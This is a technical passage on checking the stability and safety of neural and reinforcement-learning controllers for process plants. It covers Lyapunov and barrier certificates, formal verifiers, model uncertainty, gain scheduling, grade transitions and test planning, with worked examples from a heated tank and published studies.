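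**Deliberate excursions.** The engineer can manually move the plant a short way from its operating point, return control to the policy, then repeat the test from gradually larger distances. Fusion researchers use a version of this to measure how far a vertically unstable plasma can drift before the coils can no longer bring it back. *XP811 Vertical stability*, an experimental plan from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, describes the procedure for the NSTX tokamak. The operators freeze the coil commands, let the plasma drift for a set time, starting with 10 ms, and then restore control. The largest displacement from which the plasma recovers is the maximum controllable displacement.

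In such a test on the scalar plant, if the action is frozen at zero when x is 0.1, x reaches the edge at 1 after 2.3 time units. With a growth rate of 1.2, the edge is at 0.83 and x reaches it after 1.8 time units. The result therefore depends on both the real growth rate and the real actuator limit. However, the test finds only one point on the edge, in the direction the plant happens to drift.

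*Experimental vertical stability studies for ITER performance and design guidance* (Humphreys and colleagues) reports results from five tokamaks on the limits of vertical control, to guide the design of ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France. According to *ITER Vertical Stability Guidance from Multi-machine Experiments*, robust control in operating machines requires a maximum controllable displacement of more than 4 percent of the minor radius (roughly half the plasma's width). The measurement doesn't depend on how the controller computes the coil voltage, so it would also work for a neural policy.

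**Simulator runs from recorded states.** The engineer can also load a recorded plant state into the simulator and add a larger upset. This keeps the combinations of temperatures and flows realistic, but the engineer has to reconstruct any state that was not recorded, including the controller's memory. It helps to replay a logged upset unchanged first, to see whether the simulated plant recovers as the real one did. The estimated edge of the region still depends on the model, so the engineer should ideally repeat the search with the plant parameters at their least favorable plausible values.

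### Estimated, simulated and proved regions

Malik and colleagues compared two estimates of the region of attraction with the region found by simulation. They studied a unicycle that follows a circle or a wavy path, and a quadrotor that flies a loop in a vertical plane. For each system, one estimate was a small inner set, which a program verified at every point. The other was a larger set defined by a neural network, which they tested only on samples.

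| | Unicycle, circle | Unicycle, wavy path | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Starts in the box that return | 84.8% | 95.0% | 56.2% |
| Share of these in the verified set | 6.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Share of these in the sample-tested estimate | 72.0% | 83.4% | 19.1% |

The last row gives averages over four training runs. The verified set for the quadrotor is almost empty even though more than half of all starts return. The function that defines this set measures path-following error, which can be small even when the quadrotor has no thrust. The controller is undefined at zero thrust, so the set has to stay tiny to exclude those states. A small verified set is therefore weak evidence that the true region is small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) point out in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that proofs for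 neural controllers can also be conservative because the true region may extend beyond the box that the program checked.

The larger estimates are much closer to the simulated regions, but they contain mistakes that none of the 50,000 original starts revealed. Malik and colleagues then drew a million new starts for each system, simulated those that fell inside any of its four estimates, and found one failing start per system. The controllers in this comparison were explicit formulas, and only the estimates came from neural networks, so the percentages don't indicate how large learned policies' regions are.

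Li and colleagues tested neural controllers with checks of different strength. After the first training stage, every cart-and-pole controller passed a test on random starts, but none passed a targeted search for states where its Lyapunov function fails to decrease, and none had a stability proof. After a second training stage, they passed the search and had proofs. On a quadrotor with 12 states, more than a million sampled runs all converged, but the search still found violations after the second stage. Both results can hold because a violation invalidates the proof at that state, but the plant may still return from it.

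## Learned Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A region of attraction estimated from trials can include untested initial states from which the controller fails. A verified certificate rules out such states for a stated model of the plant, because its conditions hold at every point of the region it covers. In recent work the certificate is usually a neural network, since a suitable formula is hard to guess when the policy is also a network.

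### The Lyapunov conditions, checked by hand

A Lyapunov function V must be zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every trajectory. If f(x) is the rate at which the closed loop changes the state, the last condition is

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0

The left side is the rate of change of V. For a policy that acts in steps, V must be smaller at the next state than at the current one.

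The scalar plant with a limited actuator can be checked by hand. Its state follows x' = x + u, and the policy clips −2x to between −1 and 1. With V = x², V changes at a rate of 2x·x'. For x between 0 and 0.5, x' = −x, so this rate is −2x². Between 0.5 and 1, the action is −1 and the rate is −2x(1 − x), which is also negative. The rate is zero at x = 1 and positive beyond it. The same holds for negative x by symmetry, so V = x² proves that the state returns to 0 from every start with |x| < 1.

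This happens to be the exact region of attraction. Verification programs usually require V to fall at a minimum rate, V' ≤ −κV for some positive κ, which shrinks the proved region. With κ = 0.1, the proved region for the scalar plant ends at |x| = 0.95.

With two or more states, V can fall everywhere in a box while the plant leaves the box through one side, into states that nobody has checked. The proof therefore covers only a level set, meaning the states in the box where V is below some value ρ, and the plant must not be able to leave the box from there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, turn this into one statement that a program can check at every state x in the box. For a policy that acts in steps, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state is in the box and

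V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

In continuous time, the check becomes impractical close to the operating point. At x = 0.001 on the scalar plant, V falls by only 0.000002 per unit time, and a program that works with approximate bounds cannot distinguish that from zero. A trained network may also have its minimum slightly off the operating point. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore excludes a small inner level set. The proof shows that the plant enters this set within a finite time and stays there, which is called practical stability. Linear analysis at the operating point can often cover the inner set.

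### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is positive at safe states and zero on the boundary of the safe set. The closed loop must satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

for some positive number α. The condition lets the plant approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. For the heated tank, with temperature again taken as the whole state, let h = 90 − T and α = 0.2 per minute. At 80 °C the liquid may warm by up to 2 °C per minute, at 89 °C by only 0.2 °C per minute, and at 90 °C not at all.

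A barrier function proves that the plant stays within its limits, but not that it returns to its setpoint. Under the tank policy with extra resting points, a run that starts at 75 °C satisfies the barrier condition throughout but ends at 80 °C. A Lyapunov function proves the return to 60 °C for starts below 70.7 °C, but on a plant with several state variables, its level set may include states that break a limit. If the whole level set lies inside the safe set, the Lyapunov function proves both safety and the return to the setpoint, because the plant never leaves the level set. Neither function proves that a start outside its region fails.

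A control barrier function is a weaker result than a barrier certificate. It shows that some permitted action would keep the plant safe, but not that the policy chooses that action. Suppose the scalar plant must not exceed x = 0.8. The strongest action gives x' = −0.2 there, so a control barrier function exists. A policy that outputs only −0.5 there gives x' = 0.3 and takes the plant over the limit.

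### Training on counterexamples

To learn a Lyapunov function V, a training program starts with a network that represents V, and often a second network for the policy. It samples states, calculates the rate of change of V at each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions. A search program then looks for states inside the proposed level set where V rises. The training program adds these counterexamples to its data and resumes training. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier tries to prove the conditions for the whole level set. The largest level set that passes is the proved region.

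On the scalar plant, suppose the first proposal is V = x² with ρ = 1.44, which implies that every start within 1.2 of the origin returns to it. The search finds a counterexample at x = 1.1, where V rises at a rate of 0.22. Retraining the policy cannot help because the action is already at its limit, so ρ has to come down to 1. On a larger plant, the same kind of counterexample could instead come from a poor policy or a poorly shaped V, so the program has to try retraining the policy, changing V and lowering ρ.

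An average violation of zero on the samples does not prove that the certificate is valid. Suppose a plant has six states and V rises inside a box whose sides are a tenth of each state's range. The box fills a millionth of the volume, so 10,000 random samples have about a 1 percent chance of hitting it. Searching along the gradient of the violation finds such regions far more often, but can also miss them.

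Training can also remove counterexamples by shrinking the region to almost nothing. To prevent this, Li and colleagues, in their 2025 study of neural controllers, begin with a stage that estimates the region of attraction. They train V to approximate a function that rises from near 0 at the operating point to 1 exactly at the edge of the region. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(∫ |x(t)|² dt)

where the integral runs over the whole future trajectory from x. A start that never returns has an infinite integral, so W is 1. On the scalar plant, W is 0.12 at x = 0.5, 0.78 at 0.9 and 0.997 at 0.99.

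They train on counterexamples only after this first stage, with a penalty that keeps the level sets from changing much. On the cart with a pole and on a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, training on counterexamples alone never produced a controller that passed even a test from random starting states. Neither did replacing the guided samples in the first stage with random ones.

### Logical solvers and bound propagation

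The verifier must determine whether a condition holds at infinitely many states. One kind of verifier, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, takes the negation of the desired condition as a logical formula. For the scalar plant, the formula would be that V does not fall at some nonzero x in the level set. If the solver proves that no x satisfies the formula, the certificate holds. The best-known solver for this purpose, dReal, handles general nonlinear functions, but its run time grows quickly with the size of the plant and the networks.

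The other kind calculates guaranteed bounds on the rate of change of V over a whole box of states. If the upper bound is negative, the condition holds everywhere in the box. The scalar plant's policy makes a convenient example, because a network with two ReLUs reproduces it exactly:

u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1)

To prove that V falls for x between 0.1 and 0.9, the program has to show that x + u is negative there. Plain interval arithmetic bounds each quantity separately. The first ReLU lies between 1.2 and 2.8 and the second between 0 and 0.8, so u is at most 0.6 and x + u is at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that x + u is negative, because it combines the largest x with neuron outputs that occur only at other values of x.

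Bound propagation keeps the dependence on x by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. The first ReLU is always active on this range and equals 2x + 1. The second is at most x − 0.1. Substituting both gives u ≤ −x − 0.1, so x + u is at most −0.1, which completes the proof.

When the lines are too loose to decide the sign, the program splits the box in two and tries again, because straight lines fit a smaller box better. This method is called branch and bound. Plain intervals also succeed on the scalar example after repeated halving, but they need 11 pieces where the lines need one. α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It often splits the side with the greatest influence on the bound, measured as the slope in that direction times the side's length. It also searches each undecided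 box for counterexamples. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

### Quadratic constraints on the neurons

A third method replaces each neuron by an inequality. The output w of a ReLU or tanh neuron always lies between zero and its input v, so

w·(v − w) ≥ 0

If the plant is linear, everything in the loop except the neurons is linear. The designer then looks for a quadratic V that cannot grow for any neuron outputs that satisfy the inequalities. This takes a single convex optimization, called a semidefinite program, and no splitting into boxes.

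The drawback is that each inequality allows many functions besides the real neuron. On the scalar plant, write w for the clipped value of 2x, so that x' = x − w. The inequality allows w = 0, in which case x grows, so the method cannot prove stability from every start. This is correct here, because the loop is not stable from every start. If the designer considers only |x| ≤ 0.9, w has the same sign as x and is at least 1.11 times its size, so V = x² falls. With larger networks, the extra functions can make the test fail on a stable loop, so a failed test is not evidence of instability.

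Junnarkar and colleagues use this method to certify a disk margin for the whole network instead of for its slopes at one operating point. They place an uncertain block at the actuator, with input v_p and output w_p. The energy of its output (the integral of w_p² over time) can be at most α² times the energy of its input. Let x contain the states of the plant and the network together, and let v_k and w_k be the inputs and outputs of the neurons. The test looks for a positive definite matrix X and non-negative numbers λ such that

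d/dt(xᵀXx) + Σ λ_p·(α²v_p² − w_p²) + Σ 2λ_k·w_k(v_k − w_k) ≤ 0

for all values of x, w_p and w_k. The neuron terms are never negative, and the terms for the uncertain block cannot add up to a negative total over time. V = xᵀXx therefore never exceeds its starting value, whatever the block does within its limit. All the terms are quadratic, so the program only has to check that one matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Repeating the test by bisection on α gives the largest margin that the method can certify.

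The block may be nonlinear and may change with time, which makes the result stronger than a linear disk margin but harder to achieve. The plant model needs a finite number of states, so a designer would have to approximate the heated tank's dead time.

During training, a reinforcement learning step first updates the network to improve the reward. If the new network fails the test, the program replaces it with a nearby one that passes. The experiment used a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, with a network of 16 neurons and two memory variables. The required disk margin was 0.353, which means the loop must stay stable under gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43 or a phase change of 20 degrees. Averaged over three training runs each, networks trained without the test scored about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000 points, the certified network about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same certified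 margin about 1,500. Requiring the margin therefore lowered the network's reward by about a quarter on this plant, but the network still clearly outperformed the linear controller.

However, the certificate does not cover the plant in the simulator. Junnarkar and colleagues certified the margin on a rigid model with two states, while the simulated rod could bend and had four states. The flexible model's equations show that, at high frequencies, the tip of the rod moves only about an eighth as far as the rigid model predicts, and in the opposite direction. This gain factor of about −0.13 is outside the certified disk. The evidence that the network controls the flexible rod therefore comes only from simulation.

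### Proved plants up to 2026

The 2025 study by Li and colleagues shows how quickly the cost of a proof grows with the number of states. They extended α,β-CROWN to continuous-time plants and compared it with dReal:

| Plant | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking | 2 | 1.9 minutes | 3.8 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 25 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 hours | 3.9 seconds |
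| Cart and pole | 4 | No answer | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | – | 58 hours |

The last proof is also weaker than the others because it checks only a very thin shell around one level set. This shows that the quadrotor never leaves the set, but not that it converges. Its convergence, and two other plants with six states, were tested only by searching for counterexamples. Continuous-time proofs take a lot of computation partly because the rate of change of V is a sum of products, and linear bounds on products are loose. Policies that act in steps avoid these products because the program only has to compare V at two successive states.

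The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes a Lyapunov problem of this discrete kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problem, which uses a quadrotor with six states and a model with only 275 parameters. The plant model is a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations. In each of the 80 cases, the verifier must determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a ring between two level sets, with less than half a minute per case on average. Two programs, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 80, proving the condition in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. No other program proved any case, although two found 8 and 9 of the counterexamples.

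Another problem in the competition covers safety certificates, which have to show that the plant stays within its constraints. The plants have two to six states, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three programs settled all 12 cases, proving six certificates and refuting six. Failures are expected because the problem set includes certificates from both before and after fine-tuning.

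Verifiers can have bugs, and a wrong proof is worse than none. Across the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, the organizers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, none from Vibecheck, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT. They detect a wrong proof only when another program produces a valid counterexample, so some may have gone unnoticed. An engineer can reduce this risk by running two independently written verifiers. That is becoming easier. Two researchers produced Vibecheck in two months by having the AI system Claude write the code. Ladner and colleagues also suggest, as a long-term goal, requiring verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

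By these standards, certifying a small policy on the heated tank looks feasible, because the tank has only four state variables with one-minute updates. A distillation column with a separate composition on each of 30 trays has at least 30 state variables, far more than the plants in these studies.

### Policies already trained by reinforcement learning

Most of these proofs concern policies trained together with their certificates. A policy already trained by reinforcement learning is harder to certify, because its designer cannot adjust it to suit V. The future cost J estimated during training is a natural candidate for V. But training usually discounts future costs, so J may not fall at every step even if the loop is stable.

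Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, add a correction to J and relax the condition. Instead of falling at every step, V has to fall on a weighted average over the next M steps:

(σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) / M < V(x)

Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the non-negative weights σ must average at least 1. Consider a plant with two states, a and b, where the next a is 2b and the next b is 0.2a. From a = 0 and b = 1, the function V = a² + b² rises from 1 to 4 and then drops to 0.16. The rise violates the ordinary condition. But every state shrinks to 40 percent of its size in two steps, so V meets the relaxed condition with M = 2 and almost all the weight on the second step.

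The improvement is easy to measure on a linear plant, x_next = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step. The optimal policy stabilizes this plant for every discount factor γ above 1/3. A standard method that adds a quadratic term to J proves stability only for γ above 0.81. Using two steps lowers this limit to 0.62, and using more steps brings it closer to 1/3.

Under the relaxed condition, V may rise for a while, so the plant can leave the level set before it converges, and the certificate no longer doubles as a barrier. An engineer with a temperature limit just outside the level set needs a separate proof that the temperature stays within that limit.

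For nonlinear plants, Long and colleagues trained certificates for policies that swing a pendulum, or a pole on a cart, up to vertical, using M = 15 and M = 20. The condition held at every sampled state, but they did not prove it for the states in between. Formal verification of such a policy together with its certificate and learned weights remains too demanding for current tools. They did obtain proofs with α,β-CROWN when they trained small policies and certificates together and fixed the weights in advance. The volume of the proved region was:

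| Plant | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor, six states | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The region for the pendulum more than doubled, while the other two grew by about 10 percent. Verification took longer with more steps, because the program has to bound every intermediate state.

### The model and the real plant

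The main objection to certificates is that they apply to a model's equations, which the real plant may not obey. For the scalar plant as modeled, V = x² correctly certifies a start at 0.9, but if the true growth rate is 1.2, the real plant diverges from that start.

A partial answer is to prove the conditions for a whole set of plants. Suppose the growth rate may lie anywhere between 1 and 1.2, and an outside disturbance may add or subtract up to 0.1 from x'. When the action is at its limit, the worst case for x' is 1.2x − 0.9, so V is sure to fall only if x is below 0.75. Near zero, the worst case is −0.8x + 0.1, so V is sure to fall only if x is above 0.125. The certificate therefore proves that a plant starting within 0.75 of zero ends up within 0.125 of zero and stays there. The proved region is a quarter narrower than before, but the proof covers every plant in the set.

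The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a version for policies that act in steps. Let w be the disturbance at one step and ψ(w) a function that is never larger than ν. If

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w)

throughout the level set V ≤ ρ, the next state always stays in the checked box, and ν/κ is at most ρ, then the plant never leaves the level set. Take a loop in which a temperature deviation shrinks by 20 percent per step and disturbances add up to 0.1 °C. V = x² satisfies the condition with κ = 0.2 and ψ = 5w², so ν is 0.05 and the smallest permitted ρ is 0.25. The certificate limits the deviation to 0.5 °C, which is also the true worst case.

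Uncertain parameters can enter the verifier in the same way, as additional inputs with a stated range. Each one adds a dimension to the box and can greatly increase the run time, which is already 21 hours for four states. Some parameters also move the equilibrium. If the tank's heater may be 10 percent weaker than in the model, a policy without integral action can settle at 58.9 °C. A certificate for the whole parameter range can then prove convergence only to a band that includes 58.9 °C, not to 60 °C itself.

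The proof also lets an engineer test the objection by measurement. Instead of testing recovery from every large upset, the engineer only has to check whether the model's error over one step stays within the bound. Ordinary records can help with this, whichever controller was running. For each minute of data, the engineer predicts the next temperature from the current state and action and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. The bound has to exceed the largest of these differences by a margin.

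The records must include the conditions that the certificate is supposed to cover. Records from a quiet month between 58 and 62 °C might contain differences of no more than 0.1 °C per minute, which would seem to justify a bound of 0.2 °C per minute. But a 6 °C drop in feed temperature would change the liquid's temperature by 0.57 °C in the first minute, almost three times the bound. States near the edge of the certified region are harder to cover because the plant rarely reaches them. The engineer can record some of them by deliberately driving the plant there under a conventional controller. If the plant has never been near the edge, it is safer to certify a smaller region that the data cover.

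Checking a bound on missing dynamics, such as the one in the disk margin, needs a different measurement. The engineer applies sine waves to the actuator at several frequencies and operating points and divides each measured response by the modelled one. Every ratio should lie inside the certified disk. A half-minute error in the tank's dead time fails this test for a disk margin of 0.353, because it adds more than 20 degrees of lag to any oscillation with a period shorter than about nine minutes. The loop may well remain stable, since its gain is low at high frequencies, but this certificate does not prove that it will. Uncertainty bounds that widen with frequency, which are standard in linear robust control, suit such errors better.

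The one-step comparison can continue while the policy runs. If a measurement differs from the prediction by more than the bound, the certificate no longer applies, and the software can switch to the fallback controller before the temperature has changed much.

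## Throughput changes, grade transitions and turndown

A certificate covers one model of the plant, usually at one throughput and one setpoint, but few plants stay at one operating point. They switch between product grades and change throughput with demand, and when demand is low they run at turndown, well below their design throughput. Each of these changes alters the plant's gain, time constants and dead time, so a policy that works well at one operating point may fail at another, or during the transition between them.

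### Halving the flow through the tank

Halving the flow through the heated tank doubles its heater gain, time constant and dead time, because the liquid spends twice as long in the tank and on its way to the thermometer. If the policy's slope stays at 1.5 percent per degree, the loop changes as follows:

| Flow | Heater gain | Time constant | Dead time | Loop gain | Gain margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
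| Full | 2 °C per % | 10 min | 2 min | 3 | 2.8 | 4.8 min |
| Half | 4 °C per % | 20 min | 4 min | 6 | 1.4 | 1.9 min |
| One third | 6 °C per % | 30 min | 6 min | 9 | 0.94 | Unstable |

The gain margin in every row is 8.5 divided by the loop gain. Lower flow stretches the time constant and the dead time by the same factor, which slows the loop but leaves its critical gain at 8.5. The loop becomes unstable below about 35 percent of design flow. A half-hour test could easily miss the instability, because at one third of design flow the swings repeat every 22 minutes and each is only about 17 percent larger than the last.

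The point where the loop settles also changes with flow. Holding 60 °C takes 20 percent power at full flow but 10 percent at half flow. A policy with no integral action and no flow input settles at 65.7 °C at half flow, so the engineer has to calculate its margins at that temperature.

Conventional controllers have the same problem. With the gentle PI settings, the tank's gain margin falls from 3.9 to 1.6 at half flow, and the loop becomes unstable below about 39 percent flow.

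Low load also makes equipment faults more noticeable. For example, a sticking valve may move only in jumps of 1 percent of its travel. If flow is proportional to the valve's opening, each jump changes the flow by 2 percent when the valve is half open, but by 20 percent when it is 5 percent open. At the smaller opening, the loop may cycle around its setpoint without settling.

Some limits matter only at low load, so a policy trained only at normal load has no experience of them. If the tank's heater cannot run below 8 percent power, the policy can cut power by 12 percentage points at full flow, enough to cancel 24 °C of excess heating. At half flow it can cut only 2 points, worth 8 °C, and at 40 percent flow it cannot cut power at all. A distillation column needs enough vapor to stop liquid falling through the holes in its trays, and the blowers at a wastewater plant have a minimum airflow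 that may supply more oxygen than the plant needs at night.

### Stable at each point, unstable on the way

A policy that tests as stable at every grade and throughput can still fail during a change between them. This can happen with the earlier tank policy that has three resting points. With the setpoint at 60 °C, the tank returns to 60 °C only from temperatures below 70.7 °C. Suppose the same policy also reaches and holds 75 °C whenever that is the setpoint. Raising the setpoint from 60 to 75 °C then works. But if an operator lowers it from 75 to 60 °C in one step, the tank starts outside the region of attraction for 60 °C and ends up at 80 °C. Lowering the setpoint gradually may avoid this, because the temperature then stays close to each intermediate resting point.

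Even tiny deviations can grow if the plant changes quickly between operating points that are each stable. In the earlier example with two states, the next a is 2b and the next b is 0.2a, so every deviation shrinks to 40 percent of its size in two steps. Suppose a closed loop behaves this way at one operating point, and at a second, equally stable point the next a is 0.2b and the next b is 2a. If the plant starts at the first point with a = 0 and b = 1 and switches points after every step, a is 2 and b is 0 after one step, and a is 0 and b is 4 after two. The deviation therefore quadruples every two steps. If the plant instead spends three steps at each point, the deviation shrinks to 64 percent of its size over six steps.

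*Stability and Robustness of Slowly Time-Varying Linear Systems*, by Shamma and Athans, reviews the general result behind this example. If a linear system would be stable with its parameters frozen at any moment, it is also stable when they vary slowly enough. The paper extends the result to a class of systems in which past states affect the present one. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Gain Scheduling*, use a resonant system with a changing resonance frequency to show what can go wrong when the variation is fast.

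A control loop doesn't have to be stable at every operating point it passes through during a transition. The tank can spend ten minutes at one third of its flow during a shutdown without trouble, because the swings there take more than an hour and a half to double in size.

### Classical gain scheduling

Control engineers usually handle a wide operating range with gain scheduling. They tune a linear controller at several operating points, and the software interpolates between the settings according to a measured variable. For the tank this variable is the flow, q, as a fraction of its design value. The settings

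kp = 0.95·q and ki = 0.14·q²

keep the gain margin at 3.9 for every constant flow. The smaller kp cancels the larger heater gain, and the integral slows down in step with the plant. If the schedule lists only full and half flow and interpolates in a straight line, ki comes out 11 percent too high at three quarters of the flow. The engineer can calculate this error in advance and decide that it is harmless.

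A neural policy that takes the flow as an input could learn the same gain schedule. But an interpolated gain always lies between the two neighboring gains in the table, whereas ordinary training does not limit a network's slope between two flows in its training data. Below the lowest listed flow, a lookup table can hold its last setting, while a ReLU network extrapolates its outermost linear law indefinitely.

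The network has the advantage of adapting to many variables at once without anyone choosing them, but this makes it harder to check that those variables change slowly enough. *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants* points out that in nonlinear plants, the varying parameter may be the setpoint trajectory or the plant's output. A neural policy typically responds to both, and the output can change as fast as the plant does.

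### A policy with a PID layer

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches by training a network to schedule PID gains. The network has three layers of 16 neurons. It takes the current and two previous values of the measurements and setpoints, and outputs the gains of two PID controllers within fixed limits. A PID layer then computes the change in each action from the errors and the current gains. It adds this change to the previous action, so the actions don't jump when the gains change.

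This structure also makes local analysis easy, because all the error terms are zero once the loop has settled on its setpoint, and a small change in the gains then has no immediate effect on the action. An engineer can therefore calculate the margins at the setpoint as for an ordinary PID controller with the same gains. During a transition, the errors are not zero and the network can change the gains at every sample, here every 12.5 seconds.

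The plant was a simulated stirred reactor in which A turns into the product B, and B turns into a waste product C. One PID controller set the temperature of the cooling jacket to control the concentration of B, and the other set the inlet flow to control the volume. Training tested many candidate networks on a range of setpoints, kept the best, and searched around them. It took about ten minutes on a laptop. For comparison, Bloor and his coauthors trained a larger network, with 128 neurons per layer, to set the jacket temperature and flow directly. They also optimized a fixed PID controller. The reward subtracts squared errors and control effort, so values closer to zero are better:

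| Test | Direct network | Fixed PID | Network with PID layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints 0.075, 0.45 and 0.75 mol/m³ | −2.08 | −1.77 | −1.33 |
| Setpoints 0.45 and 0.88 mol/m³ | – | −6.81 | −4.04 |
| Same, after further training up to 0.88 | – | – | −2.07 |
| Unmeasured change in feed concentration | −1.76 | – | −1.38 |

The first row is only a mild test of extrapolation. The lowest training setpoint was 0.1, so 0.075 is just below the training range, and the reward covers all three setpoints together. The paper calls the advantage over fixed PID in this test marginal and says the PID tuning might explain it.

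In the second row, a change of reaction regime made the loop unstable under both the fixed PID controller and the network with the PID layer. Heating the jacket increases the amount of B up to about 390 K. Above that, the second reaction consumes B faster than the first can make it, so the plant's gain changes sign. A controller with a positive gain then responds to a shortage of B by heating, which reduces B further. The network's limits allowed a negative gain, which could have prevented this, but it kept the gain large and positive because it had not been trained in this region. After further training that included 0.88, it lowered the gain and the loop was stable, but 0.88 was then within the training range.

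It is unclear how far the network had to extrapolate before it failed, because the two versions of *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* give different training ranges. The 2024 preprint lists 0.8 as the highest original training setpoint and the 2025 published version lists 0.86, though both report the same rewards. The setpoint that caused instability was therefore either 0.08 or 0.02 above the range. A PID layer evidently does little to prevent instability once the plant's gain has changed sign.

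In the last row, the feed concentration changed to 1.75 mol/m³. Both networks had trained on changes to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9, so 1.75 required only interpolation, although the policies could not measure the change. Bloor and his coauthors credit the PID layer for the better result, which is plausible because integral action removes offset. The comparison has no result for a PID controller with fixed gains, so it doesn't show whether adjusting the gains helped.

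Later work also uses structured policies. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) trains a network to choose an operating recipe and PID parameters for a semi-batch polymerization reactor, and reports acceptable performance even early in training. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) draws on iterative learning control, in which the errors of one batch help correct the next.

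### Direction and distance

A grade change can be much harder in one direction than in the other. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, simulated a polymer reactor that switches between a grade made at 350 K and one made at 355 K. They trained each policy on recorded runs of PI controllers with random tunings. On the scale below, 0 is the worst of those runs and 100 is the best.

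| Controller | Start-up | 350 to 355 K | 355 to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Network copying the PI actions | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Same, with corrected actions | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |

The copying network did well in the first direction, but on the return to 350 K it did almost as badly as the worst PI run. The authors had expected the return to be easier, since it moves the reactor away from thermal runaway at about 365 K. But many of the recorded controllers were slow to restore the polymer concentration, and the network reproduced their average behavior. A second network corrected this by estimating the tracking error for each possible action and nudging the first network's action toward a lower estimate. Implicit Q-learning, which favors the recorded actions that led to higher rewards, did well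 in both directions. A test in only the first direction would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

Testing one transition also gives little evidence about others. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) tested a different learned controller on a simulated paper machine changing from 64 g/m² to 102 g/m² paper while the ash content rose from 7 to 17 percent. On average, the controller scored higher than the best recorded grade change. The machine makes seven grades, so there are 42 possible transitions, and the study tested one. The simulator was a linear model with the same gains at every grade, so it could not reproduce a plant whose gain changes during the transition.

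At turndown, even a well-tuned conventional controller can fail. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulated a 40-stage distillation column at changed feed rates. PID gains tuned at the design feed did not carry over to feeds 20 percent higher or lower. The predictive controller used a new linear model at each operating point, but no fixed set of weights worked well both at the design point and away from it. The best compromise still failed at the lowest feed, where one combination of the two control actions moves the product compositions thousands of times as much as another.

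Rosenthal then let a large language model choose the composition setpoints every five minutes, while the predictive controller still ran the column. Compared with the predictive controller alone, this cut the tracking error by more than half when the task was to reach new targets away from the design point, but made the error about ten times as large when the task was to reject disturbances. Good performance during transitions therefore does not imply good performance at a fixed operating point either.

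The longest record of a learned controller under changing conditions comes from a butadiene purification column in Japan. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that the controller has been in use for more than four years, a period that included regular shutdowns, and that it coped with seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in feed composition. The control system's vendor sponsored the article, which gives no throughput figures.

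### The test matrix

A test plan for the operating range has to cover both fixed points and the changes between them. Suppose the tank makes three grades, with setpoints of 50, 60 and 75 °C, and the policy trained at full and half flow:

| Part of the matrix | Conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | 4 flows × 3 setpoints × 2 directions of load | 24 |
| Grade changes | 6 ordered pairs × 2 flows × 3 ramp rates | 36 |
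| Throughput changes | Up and down × 3 setpoints × 3 ramp rates | 18 |
| Start-up | 3 setpoints × 2 takeover temperatures | 6 |

The ramp rates could be an instant step, a ramp lasting about one settling time of the loop, and a ramp lasting ten. If the policy passes the slow ramps and fails the fast ones, the plant can still use it with a limit on the ramp rate. The start-up runs begin at the lowest and highest temperatures at which the policy may take over, with the heater power and any controller memory set to the values they would have at takeover. At two hours each, the 84 runs would occupy the real tank for a week, so most of them should be done in a simulator. The plant parameters stay at their nominal values for each flow, and a later sweep of uncertain parameters can start from the points where the policy performed worst.

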